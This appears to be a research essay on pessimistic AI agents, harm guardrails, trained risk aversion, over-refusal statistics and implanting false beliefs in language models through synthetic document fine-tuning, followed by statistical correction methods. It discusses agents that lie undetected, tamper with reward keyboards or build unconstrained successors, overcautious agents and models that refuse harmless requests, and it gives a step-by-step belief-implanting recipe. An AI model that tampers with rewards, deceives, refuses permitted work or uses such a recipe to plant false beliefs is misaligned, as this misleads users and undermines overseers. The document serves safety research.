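In Cohen's later post *Safety cases for Pessimism*, an adversary, which could be a neural network, replaces the ranked list. It is trained to predict low rewards, but its loss, a measure of how badly it fits the agent's records, can be at most slightly higher than the best model's. The agent trains inside the adversary's world-model, then acts in the real world and collects more data.

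The permitted extra loss plays the role of β. If the loss is the negative logarithm of a model's weight, B's loss in the example is 1.67 higher than A's, and C's is 2.77 higher than A's. An allowance of 2 therefore lets the adversary choose B, and an allowance of 3 also lets it choose C.

The post argues that such an agent will not lie. Suppose every lie in the training data earned the lowest possible reward. The data then fit two world-models. In the first, people punish only the lies they can recognise, and in the second, every lie is punished. An honest answer earns a reward of 0.6 in both. A lie too subtle for anyone to notice earns 0.9 in the first and 0 in the second. The agent tries such lies during training, the adversary punishes them, and the agent learns to answer honestly, even if the first world-model is more likely.

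This works only if the records contain almost no unpunished lies. Suppose the second world-model gives every lie a 99% chance of punishment, and the records include ten lies that human raters missed. Each missed lie adds 4.6 to the second model's loss, for a total of 46, while the first model incurs little loss on any of them. The adversary could use the second model only if its allowance were so large that it could also use very many absurd models. Designers can avoid the problem by writing the lies themselves, so that they know which ones to punish, but their lies may not resemble the ones a capable agent would think of.

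The adversary's network must also have learned a concept of lying that extends to unseen cases. It could fit the records equally well with a world-model that punishes only the kinds of lie in the training data, or with one that punishes every unfamiliar statement, honest or not. The push towards low rewards favours broader punishment, but it doesn't distinguish lies from unfamiliar honest statements.

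The post answers the worry about unfamiliar situations by arguing that nothing is unfamiliar inside the adversary's world, because the agent can try out novel actions there. But the agent eventually acts in the real world, where the results of a novel action may look nothing like the adversary's prediction. The agent may also find actions that the adversary's network mistakenly overrates, just as language models find outputs that reward models overrate.

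The argument about tampering is similar. An agent's reward might depend on how satisfied the operators are, or on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that an ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from taking over the keyboard to find out which is true. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would value taking over the keyboard no more than if its reward depended on the operators' satisfaction, in which case doing so would probably earn it very little.

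The evidence is more favourable here because both theories fit every observation equally well as long as nobody tampers successfully. Bengio and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on preventing harm from agents, make the same point about theories of what has happened and theories of what gets recorded. But the first successful tampering supports the wrong theory. If the resulting high reward had a 1% chance under the operator theory and a 99% chance under the keyboard theory, the odds shift by a factor of 99 towards the keyboard theory, and after a few more such rewards the operator theory may drop out of the plausible set. Pessimism can therefore help prevent the first tampering, but it protects much less afterwards.

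The post applies the same method to a puzzle by Christiano, Cotra and Xu. They ask how to train a reporter that reveals what an AI system knows, for example whether a thief has taken a diamond and faked the camera footage. A reporter trained on human judgments might learn to report what a person watching the footage would think. The post proposes training many reporters and raising the alarm if any of them reports the diamond missing. This works if at least one reporter is accurate, but adding reporters increases the rate of false alarms. If 20 reporters each wrongly raise the alarm in 1% of cases, and their mistakes are independent, 18% of cases will produce a false alarm.

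### An agent that dares nothing

When β is high enough for a strong guarantee, the plausible set may include, for every possible action, a world in which that action leads to disaster. Cohen and Hutter's agent then leaves every choice to the mentor, which is safe but makes the agent useless. The theorem that the agent rarely asks the mentor in the long run still holds, but the agent may never reach that stage. Nobody has shown that any setting of β is both high enough to be safe and low enough for the agent to be much better than a person.

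Experiments with simpler agents suggest that the problem is real. In 2003, Chris Gaskett found that learning to maximise the worst-case result did more harm than good, a result Cohen and Hutter cite. Gaskett instead assumed that the agent has some chance of taking the worst action, rather than the best, at each future step. Cohen and Hutter's β similarly lets a designer ignore the least likely disasters, but their safety theorem may require a β so high that the agent ignores very few.

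Planning for the worst plausible world and penalizing side effects are both meant to prevent catastrophes without any knowledge of what people value. It is not clear that such a method can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace ordinary AI systems. An agent that plans for the worst may also fail in an emergency. If a dam is about to burst and the only remedy is something nobody has tried, the agent won't try it unless the mentor does.

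Pessimism still has a use despite this objection, because uncertainty about a new situation is not enough to make an agent cautious. If an unfamiliar floor tile is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, its expected value is zero, and an agent that maximises expected value will walk across it to save a little time. To be cautious, the agent must also be averse to the bad possibility, and planning for the worst case is one way to make it so.

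*Safety cases for Pessimism* proposes limiting the value lost to pessimism by making the agent pessimistic only about selected questions. The agent would assume the worst about whether it is telling a lie, but use ordinary averages for questions such as whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. Suppose the ferry theory has a weight of 0.001, and a trip is worth nothing if the theory is true and 0.6 otherwise. Full pessimism with a very high β would value the trip at zero, while averaging would value it at 0.5994. Designers could also penalise complicated world-models more heavily, so that the adversary can't use the ferry theory.

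This would make the agent far more useful, but it would give up much of what made the 2020 theorem attractive. That theorem covers disasters nobody has thought of. Designers can make an agent pessimistic about a selected question only if they know which question to ask and have data on it.

### Bounding the chance of harm

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 is pessimistic only about whether an action will cause harm. It does not change the agent's estimates of reward, but it blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives that action too high a chance of harm.

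Suppose three theories have weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and their estimates of the chance of harm are 1%, 20% and 90%. The weighted average is 8.3%. The second theory has 16% of the combined weight of the first two, and the third has 5% of the weight of all three. If the minimum share, α, is 0.1, the guardrail keeps the first two theories and reports the higher of their estimates, 20%. If α is 0.04, it keeps all three and reports 90%.

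Bengio and colleagues also prove two simpler bounds. If observations are independent and all come from the same source, the guardrail can use the theory with the highest product of weight and chance of harm, which here is the third, at 0.045. Given enough data, that theory's estimate is never below the true risk, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. The other bound, which allows for changing conditions, is the largest product divided by both the true theory's prior weight and the permitted chance that the bound fails. If these are 10% and 5%, the bound on the chance of harm is 0.045 / 0.005, or 900%, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 100%.

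The game with exploding rewards shows why these bounds are hard to use. When α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions with a true 50% chance of causing an explosion. It looked reliable overall only because it overestimated the risk of safer actions. Even a guardrail that knew the true risks allowed many deaths when it accepted any action with up to a 10% chance of harm. If every action in a 25-step game had a 10% chance of killing the player, the player would die in 93% of games.

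The bound doesn't solve overcaution either. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems and suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, as Cohen and Hutter do. LawZero's later honest predictor puts the caution in a threshold instead of the bound.

### Golden handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect without searching for the worst world-model. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent believes that anything new could raise its rewards only slightly but could lower them a great deal.

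The agent maximises its average expected reward as usual, but yields to a mentor whenever the best value it expects falls to −1 or lower. If p is the chance that every future reward will be −L, that value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of this disaster is enough to make the agent yield. The agent also lets a mentor act at random times, but less and less often, to learn from what the mentor does.

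The new agent has a proven rate of learning, which the 2020 agent lacked. Over T steps, the number of steps on which it is noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). This result follows from a bound on the total of the squared shortfalls, and that bound includes the term 6(L + 1)² × T^(2/3). Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so the total can never exceed T. With L = 999, however, that term alone is larger than T until the agent has taken about 2 × 10²⁰ steps, so the bound is uninformative before then. The agent may learn much faster in practice, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

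Ebtekar and Cohen also prove that the agent, when acting for itself, will never be the first to cause an event if L is at least 2^(K + C). Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, and C is a constant. Every extra bit doubles the required L and roughly quadruples the main terms of the performance bound. If recognising a catastrophe takes a 1,000-bit program, about the length of a sentence, L has to be greater than 10³⁰⁰. The 2020 agent's safety bound was looser and also depended on the complexity of the environment.

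Like its predecessor, the agent is not computable, and it avoids harmless novelty, including any achievement beyond its mentors' abilities. It could also build a successor without its constraints, and a mentor who later took over from the original agent might be unable to stop that successor. Ebtekar and Cohen leave experiments to future work, though they cite the pessimistic reward model of Xu and colleagues as evidence that developers can train pessimism into neural networks.

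### Mentors and learned approximations

Asking a mentor for help also takes up the mentor's time. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the number of questions by letting the agent apply what it learns in one state to similar states, and prove that it can then learn both safely and effectively. If no capable mentor is available, an agent may have to decline to act. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies an agent that already has a policy for familiar inputs and can abstain on unfamiliar ones. An algorithm that always acts on the first input, whatever it is, can have an infinite expected loss in the worst case. Abstaining avoids this loss, but only if doing nothing is safe.

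Any practical version of these agents will also need a learned predictor in place of the ideal Bayesian one. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, calculates how accurate the learned predictor must be for an agent with golden handcuffs to ask its mentor at the right times. If the two predictors never differ by more than b in the probability of any event, whatever policy the agent follows, the expected values computed from them can differ by up to (L + 1) × b.

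With L = 999 and b = 0.001, the difference can be as large as 1. A designer can allow for this by having the agent ask whenever its estimated value is 0 or lower, instead of −1 or lower. The agent will then ask whenever the ideal agent would. With b = 0.01, the difference can be as large as 10, so the adjusted threshold is 9. No value can exceed 1, so the agent asks every time. The large L that provides the safety guarantee also makes small prediction errors much more serious.

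Even if the learned agent asks at the right times, it can still choose a worse action than the ideal agent when neither would ask. Suwandi gives an example in which two actions have equal expected value to the ideal agent, so a tiny prediction error changes which one the learned agent chooses. In one of the two possible worlds, this reduces the reward from 1 to 0.

The predictor's average error in training also gives little assurance about rare situations. If a particular history occurs in one training run out of 10,000, the error after that history can be 10,000 times the average for a whole run. There is no guarantee for histories that never occur in training, which are the unfamiliar situations where a pessimistic agent most needs to recognise that it should ask.

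## Training caution or a false belief into a language model

The estimators and agents described so far had explicit numbers that a designer could lower, such as log-odds, averages or the weights of world-models. A language model has no single internal number for how well a plan will go. A designer can ask it for a probability and subtract 1 from the log-odds, but this doesn't change the plan it writes or the tools it calls. To distort those as well, the designer has to train the distortion into the model.

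Training can make the model timid in its choices, or it can make the model's estimates pessimistic by giving it a false belief, for example that a certain kind of project fails more often than it does.

### Risk-averse choices

The research organisation Forethought, in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), proposes training AI systems to treat each extra unit of money or other resources as worth less than the last. Such a system would choose a guaranteed $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If its goals turned out to conflict with people's, it would prefer a likely, modest payment for cooperating to a rebellion with a small chance of success.

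Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, use a standard formula for this attitude:

u(x) = −exp(−0.01x),

where x is the change in the agent's own money, in dollars. A gamble is worth the certain sum that has the same average utility. For an even chance of $100 or nothing, the average of exp(−0.01x) is 0.684, and −100 × ln 0.684 is about $38. The agent therefore takes a certain $39 instead of the gamble, but turns down a certain $37. It isn't afraid of every risk, because a 75% chance of $600 is worth $138 to it.

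Large prizes soon stop mattering because the utility can never rise above zero. If a gamble succeeds with probability p and otherwise changes nothing, it is worth at most −100 × ln(1 − p), however large the prize. This limit is about $69 at even odds and $230 at 90%, so a certain $231 is better than a 90% chance of any prize.

Developers can train a model only on small gambles, but the dangerous choices would involve enormous ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on low-stakes gambles and then tested it on astronomically large ones. The untrained model chose the safe option 2% of the time. Training on worked answers raised this to about 70%, and training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%. Adjusting the model's internal activations while it ran, without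 changing its weights, gave 39%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the caution carries over, but not consistently enough to be a reliable failsafe.

Dhoot and colleagues tried to train a general character into a model instead of a habit of answering gambles in a particular way. They wrote a "constitution" of 8 to 13 first-person statements about risk. A frozen copy of the model, with the constitution in its prompt, assessed answers from a second copy that was not given the constitution. Training moved the second copy's word probabilities towards the frozen copy's. The training questions were open-ended dilemmas, not menus of numbered gambles.

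The best versions of two Qwen models still made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time when the test changed form, for instance when the model had to act through a software tool, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained directly on gambles. On two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. On all four models, statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better than instructions for particular situations.

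Getting the amount of caution right was harder. The constitution describes the model as "risk-averse, not timid", and one set of questions used gambles that the target agent would value almost the same as a guaranteed sum. The larger Gemma model answered these without calculating and was too cautious on every one. An overseer who relied on the written coefficient of 0.01 would have misjudged that model's distortion.

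The training had little effect on general ability. Average scores on a broad knowledge test stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original models'. But the training also unintentionally made all four models more inclined toward immediate rewards. Some risk aversion carried over to decisions about a user's money, although the constitution tells the model to follow the user's own attitude to risk in those decisions.

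A designer could correct the distortion more easily if they could adjust it after training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds on methods that maximise conditional value-at-risk, the average score of the worst outcomes. If ten possible answers score 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 6, 2 and 0, their average is 6.4, but the worst fifth average only 1. Earlier methods fixed the degree of risk aversion during training. Liu and colleagues train one model that takes it as a setting, so an overseer can reduce the caution without retraining. The overseer would still need to check that the model behaves like an undistorted one at the lowest setting.

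Developers may also be adding caution without recording it. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), a study of 50 language models, found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made models more averse to risk. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. The effect persisted when prompts were written to counter it, and it also affected the models' economic forecasts. Training meant to change behaviour can therefore also distort estimates, and a designer who adds a known amount of caution may not know how cautious the model already was.

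### A low bar for refusing

The most familiar trained caution in language models is refusing requests that might be harmful. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open models, most of them small and released before 2025, refused harmless requests and complied with harmful ones. The table shows results for five of them on a test that includes harmless prompts chosen because they sound risky.

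| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates had a correlation of −0.03, so a buyer can learn almost nothing about a model's safety from how often it refuses harmless requests. The models differ in many other ways, so a given model might still become safer if it refused more readily. But some developers have achieved low rates of both mistakes, while others have made their models cautious without making them much safer.

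Newer systems still refuse harmless requests. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests models that take spoken input, using harmless queries that sound dangerous. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of them and MiMo-V2-Omni 45.4%. Adding a written description of the background lowered the average refusal rate for every model, so missing context probably explains some of the refusals.

An overseer can do little with a refusal, because it contains no estimate to adjust. In another of Al Hasan and Biswas's tests, Llama-3-8B refused 2.8% of entirely harmless prompts. If 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and a model refuses all 10 along with 2.8% of the rest, it refuses about 28 harmless requests, so almost three quarters of its refusals are mistakes. To correct them, someone has to review all 38 refused requests and answer the harmless ones another way.

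The errors also affect some groups more than others. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. Its predecessor refused to respond to a user who had written only that they were proud to be Jewish. This is unfair in the same way as a lender marking down applicants from one district, although here nobody chose the bias or documented it.

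A model's refusal rate may not be enough to predict when it will refuse. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that the usual tests examine each prompt separately, and instead compares rewordings of the same request to see whether the model switches from answering to refusing. If a trivial rewording can cause that switch, the error is partly noise, which an overseer can't correct as they would a bias.

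### Implanting a belief

A false belief can shift estimates more smoothly. Suppose 20% of database migrations fail, and a designer trains a model to believe that 40% do. The typical odds of success fall from 4 to 1.5, a factor of 2.67. By Bayes' rule, the odds for each migration fall by the same factor, provided the model interprets the other evidence as before. A perfectly consistent reasoner would therefore lower every log-odds by 0.98, nearly the same as the shift of 1 in the earlier examples.

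Language models are not perfectly consistent, so the designer needs to know how thoroughly a model adopts such a belief. The main method of implanting one is synthetic document fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model on invented documents that treat the false statement as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, carry it out as follows:

1. They write several paragraphs describing a world in which the statement is true, with supporting reasons and likely consequences.
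2. A language model lists suitable types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and proposes specific documents of each type. It then writes them in full and revises them once.
3. A short marker goes at the start of each of the 40,000 documents, and 40,000 ordinary web pages go into the mixture.
4. The model trains on the mixture by predicting each next piece of text, as in its original training, except that the marker itself doesn't count towards the training loss.

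The marker and the web pages are meant to stop the model from bringing up the implanted statement in unrelated conversations. The invented documents averaged about 500 tokens (word fragments) and cost about $80 per belief to generate.

Most beliefs began to appear after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. It helped if the documents were consistent and stated the false claim directly, while realism and reputable-looking sources made little difference. A model trained only on paraphrases of one text answered direct questions about the belief as well as a model trained on varied documents, but used the belief much less in other tasks. This matters for a pessimistic planner, which needs to apply the belief when it plans.

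### Three tests of belief

Slocum and colleagues say that a model believes an implanted statement to the extent that the statement behaves like the model's genuine knowledge. They implanted 24 false statements, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, and others were false accounts of earlier events. A third group were plausible technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The last group contradicted basic knowledge, for example by claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

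The first test was whether the model used the belief without being asked about it. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F, instead of the usual 350°F, might have to program a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The second was whether the model kept the belief when challenged. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that agreed with the belief, and had another model argue against the belief for four turns. The third was whether the model's internal activations for the false statement resembled those for true ones.

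They compared fine-tuning with two methods that take less compute. One used the most convincing of 20 prompts written for each belief. The other, AlphaEdit, edits the weights that link a subject to a fact about it.

| Method | Used in other tasks | Survived challenge | Resembled true statements internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | usually | often not | usually, on a standard test |
| Direct editing | rarely | poorly | poorly |
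| Synthetic documents | usually | usually | usually, on a standard test |

Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were the main exception. The model trained on a false law of gravity used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A planner with such a belief might be pessimistic when writing a plan and accurate when reviewing it, so an overseer would need a different correction for each task. A moderate exaggeration, such as a failure rate of 40% instead of 20%, is therefore a better belief to train than a claim that migrations always fail.

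Longer reasoning did not undo the beliefs. When Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, it changed sides partway through in at most 10% of cases. Larger models generally adopted the beliefs as strongly as smaller ones, or more so. However, the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and more capable models may be better at noticing a contradiction.

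A stricter internal test still picked out most of the false statements. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true statements in a smaller model and searched for any linear pattern in its activations that separated true from false. The pattern missed all the implanted events dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated earlier, but it caught most of the other false statements. It may reflect quirks of the invented documents rather than disbelief by the model, since those documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

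### Documents labelled false

Slocum and colleagues put a line at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and that its purpose was to make language models "believe something false". In a second version, they added a summary of exactly which claims were untrue. The labels weakened beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones.

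When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the labels and recognised that the contents were false. They either didn't use this ability during training or absorbed the claims anyway. More conspicuous labels worked no better, including one that attributed the document to "Makebelievistan". Training a model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about synthetic document fine-tuning didn't stop it from absorbing the claims either.

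One kind of warning did prevent the belief. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which the prompt described the false claims and told it to pretend they were true. Once they removed the prompt, the model no longer gave the false answers. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. The same instruction at the top of documents lowered belief but did not always prevent it.

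This helps designers who distort a component deliberately, because they can apparently label their training documents honestly and still implant a plausible belief. But if the written record includes many documents that describe the false failure rate at length and then call it false, a later model trained on them might learn the rate as fact. The experiments didn't test such records, and a record that also explained the true rate in detail might be harmless. Until someone has tested this, designers have good reason to keep the invented documents, and long accounts of their contents, out of other models' training data.

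### A belief that an overseer can switch off

A belief stored in the weights is hard to remove for a single decision. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, train a model to believe whatever statement appears inside a special tag in its prompt. An overseer could put a false failure rate in the tag while the model plans, then correct the false belief by deleting the tag and asking again.

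Each training document comes after a tagged statement and treats that statement as true. Some of the tagged statements are in fact true, so that the model doesn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. The researchers also train the model on ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant one, so that it learns to answer normally in those cases. The main experiments used Qwen3-8B.

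A response counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the statement without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions about statements absent from training, the original model did so at a rate of 0.09. Training on 100 false statements raised the rate to 0.65, and training on 10,000 raised it to 0.86, or about 0.1 for each tenfold increase. For false claims from two public datasets, the rate was lower, at about 0.6 after training on 4,000 statements.

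Even at a rate of 0.86, an overseer who corrects by formula would sometimes overcorrect. Suppose the model likewise ignored the false failure rate in 14% of its estimates. In those cases, it would report the accurate 80% for a typical migration, and an overseer who added 0.98 to the log-odds would raise that to 91%. The correction would therefore make the system overconfident in about one estimate in seven. Deleting the tag and asking the model again avoids this mistake.

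The switchable belief was also easier to dislodge by challenging the model. In one test, a user asked the model whether it was sure, then told it that authoritative sources stated the opposite. The model maintained the tagged statement more often than a model with an ordinary prompt, but less often than one trained separately on documents about that statement. The same could happen to a planner in normal use. If a user pasted in accurate migration statistics, the planner might stop using the false rate partway through a conversation, and the overseer would have no obvious sign of when that happened.

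Switching the belief off works only if the belief depends on the tag. When Sutradhar and Roger trained the model on the documents alone, it still showed the false beliefs without a tag, at a rate of 0.56, or 0.77 with a higher learning rate. When they added the ordinary questions and used the lowest learning rate, belief without the tag stayed at the untrained model's level. A designer would therefore have to test the model as carefully without the tag as with it.

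A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the tagged statement about 90% of the time, but it did so without naming the prompt as its source in at most 20% of responses. Sutradhar and Roger count this as a failure because they want the model to treat the statement as its own knowledge. For deliberate pessimism it could be an advantage, since the overseer would see which answers used the false rate. Sutradhar and Roger also tried rewarding the model for acting on the statement without mentioning the tag, even in its written reasoning. This raised the measured belief rate, but they acknowledge that it may only have taught the model to stop naming its source. It would also have made it harder for the overseer to see which answers used the false rate.

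### Effects on other beliefs

An implanted belief is useful because it spreads into related reasoning, but it may spread further than the designer wants. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, the false law of gravity changed a model's estimates of astronomers' chances of finding planets around other stars. A model that believes migrations often fail might similarly recommend too many staff, distrust a reliable supplier or advise a customer to keep an obsolete database. None of these outputs includes a probability of success that an overseer could correct.

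The model may also mention the belief where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues trained one model on a false account of the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When asked how US regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases, the model brought up Relyvrio and a false trial result. The marker and the ordinary web pages made this much rarer but did not eliminate it.

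Models also invented support for their false beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger used the tag to tell one model that Microsoft was founded in Seattle in 1978. When a question mentioned the company's 1975 office in Albuquerque, the model answered that the office was an early workplace, not the founding site. A pessimistic planner could explain away a run of successful migrations in the same way, and an overseer might find its reasons convincing.

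Sutradhar and Roger also tested whether the training damaged the models' general ability to tell real things from fictional ones. They asked about 24 real things and 24 fictional ones, the latter including famous ones such as Hogwarts and names the models had never seen, such as the Ondari River. They compared the average probability the models gave to "real" for each group. The model with the switchable belief kept most of the original model's ability to tell the groups apart, while models trained on documents about a single false statement lost it. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed for either kind of model, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the damage.

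## Measuring the distortion and correcting it by formula

A designer who trains a false failure rate into a planner has to measure the resulting distortion, because the model may apply the rate to some plans and ignore it for others. The measurement and correction take five steps:

1. Collect cases with known answers, chosen at random from the kind of cases the component will face.
2. Using some of these cases, fit the relation between the component's report and the truth.
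3. Record the relation with its uncertainty, the range of reports and inputs it covers, and the version of the model.
4. Apply the inverse of the relation to new reports within that range.
5. Check the corrected figures against the remaining cases, and later against new ones.

Suppose the designer has the outcomes of 200 plans, most with about a 70% chance of success, and estimates from them that the planner understates the log-odds by 1. The standard error of that estimate is about 0.15, so the true shift could easily be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3. A report of 46% could therefore correspond to a chance of success between 63% and 76%. If none of the 200 reports was below 20%, the designer has no reliable basis for correcting a report of 5%.

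The designer can also compare the planner with an undistorted copy of itself. This comparison doesn't require real outcomes, but it measures only the error that was added deliberately. Comparing the planner with real outcomes measures the whole error, including any overconfidence the planner had before the distortion.

### Four forms of correction

| Form | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
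| Constant offset | Add 1 to every log-odds | Wrong if the distortion varies |
| Scale factor | Double every value | Doubles the random error too |
| Recalibration curve | Replace each report with the success rate of past plans that had similar reports | Needs many cases at every level |
| Correction that depends on the input | Add 1.4 for database migrations and 0.3 for other plans | Needs many cases of every kind |

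A constant offset uses the data most efficiently because every case helps to estimate the same number. But if the last row describes the true distortion and the two kinds of plan are equally common, the offset will be roughly 0.85. The system will then still underrate migrations and will overrate all other plans, even though the distortion was meant to prevent overrating.

A recalibration curve can follow a distortion of almost any shape. But if the designer divides 200 cases into ten equal groups, each has only 20 cases, and a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points. The curve may fall from one group to the next by chance. A sensible approach is to start with the offset and use a more complicated form only if the offset clearly doesn't fit the remaining cases.

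### Why removing bias can add variance

A correction estimated from known cases has its own error. Suppose a component reads 5 points too low on average, and the differences between the true values and its readings have a standard deviation of 40 points. With 20 known cases, the estimated correction has a standard error of about 9 points, so applying it usually leaves a larger bias than the original 5 points. The correction reduces the average squared error only with more than 64 cases, when its standard error falls below 5 points.

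The jackknife, a classical statistical tool, estimates bias without new data by leaving out one observation at a time and looking at how the estimate changes. Suppose a step succeeded in 7 of 10 trials, and a plan needs two such steps to succeed independently. Squaring 0.7 gives an estimate of 0.49 for the plan's chance of success, which tends to be too high because squaring exaggerates upward errors more than downward ones. Leaving out each trial in turn and squaring the new success rate gives an average of 0.4926. The jackknife multiplies the difference between this average and 0.49 by 9, one less than the number of trials, to get an estimated bias of about 0.023. Subtracting this from 0.49 gives a corrected estimate of 0.467.

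The bootstrap instead draws many new samples of ten from the ten recorded trials, with repeats allowed. The squared success rate averages 0.511 across these samples, 0.021 above the original estimate. Subtracting 0.021 from the original estimate gives 0.469.

Neither tool can detect a deliberate distortion. If someone had recorded two successes as failures, every resample would contain the same mistake. The tools correct only the bias that comes from applying a formula to a small sample.

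*Bias Correction with Jackknife, Bootstrap, and Taylor Series* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) proves that for a function used to calculate entropy, the jackknife does not make the worst-case bias shrink any faster as the sample grows. For some other functions, both the bias and the variance of the standard jackknife estimate grow without limit. Repeating the bootstrap correction indefinitely can have the same effect, so correcting twice is not necessarily better than correcting once.

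### Correcting a yes-or-no judge

Developers often use one language model to judge whether another's answers are correct. Suppose a strict judge accepts 60% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones. If 70% of the answers are correct, it accepts 0.42 + 0.015, or 43.5% of them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978:

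true share = (share accepted − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

In this example, the corrected share of correct answers is (0.435 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.70. The formula for randomized survey answers works the same way. Dividing by 0.55 makes any error in the accepted share about 1.8 times as large. If the judge accepted 60% of correct answers and 50% of incorrect ones, the multiplier would be 10.

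People also have to label some answers to measure the two acceptance rates. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, getting a 95% confidence interval narrower than 10 points takes about 200 labels, however many answers the judge assesses. The developers could instead use the 200 labels to estimate the share of correct answers directly. If the judge is equally good at recognising correct and incorrect answers, the corrected score has lower variance than this direct estimate only if the judge is right more than about 85% of the time and the true share is not too far from 50%.

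Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark on which people vote between two models' answers, and none was good enough to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Making a judge stricter can therefore make its scores harder to correct if it rejects many more correct answers.

### Distortions that cannot be undone

If a judge accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often, the formula divides by zero. For example, a judge that accepts everything gives a score of 100% whatever the true share of correct answers is, so that share can't be calculated from the score.

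A floor destroys information in the same way. Suppose a planner subtracts 30 percentage points from every estimate of a plan's chance of success and raises negative results to zero. Plans originally estimated at 5%, 15% and 30% all come out at 0%. An overseer who adds 30 points back gets 30% for all three, which is six times the original estimate for the worst plan. Pessimistic value iteration, which also raises negative values to zero, has the same problem.

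Rounding has a milder effect. If a planner subtracts 1 from the log-odds and then rounds to a whole percentage, a reported 1% could come from an original estimate anywhere between 1.3% and 4.0%. That range hardly matters if the figure is a plan's chance of success, because nobody would approve the plan at either end, but it matters a great deal if the figure is the chance of a serious accident.

An overseer can partly correct the distortion using known outcomes. If past plans reported at 0% succeeded 12% of the time, the overseer can use 12% for all plans reported at 0%, but still can't tell which of them are better. A designer can find such problems before deployment by running the component on cases with widely different known values and looking for identical outputs. The simplest remedy is to store the figure before applying the floor or rounding it.

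### Prediction-powered inference

Sometimes an overseer needs only an average, such as the share of 10,000 proposed plans that would succeed. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a model's estimates for many cases with the truth for a few:

corrected mean = mean estimate on the unlabelled cases + mean gap on the labelled cases,

where the gap is the truth minus the estimate.

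Suppose the planner's estimates for 10,000 plans average 46%. For another 200 plans, people recorded the actual outcome as 1 for success or 0 for failure. Those outcomes average 21 points higher than the planner's estimates for the same plans. The corrected mean is 46% plus 21 points, or 67%.

If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the estimates one of 0.2, the standard error is

√(0.4² / 200 + 0.2² / 10,000) = 0.028,

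or about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 61% to 73%. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 200 labelled plans, so adding more unlabelled ones would hardly narrow it. The outcomes alone would give a standard error of 3.3 points, and the overseer would need about 275 of them to match the combined estimate.

A constant distortion cancels out. If the planner subtracted another 10 points from every estimate, the mean estimate would fall to 36%, the mean gap would rise to 31 points, and the corrected mean would still be 67%. An overseer who wants only the average therefore doesn't need to know the size of a constant distortion.

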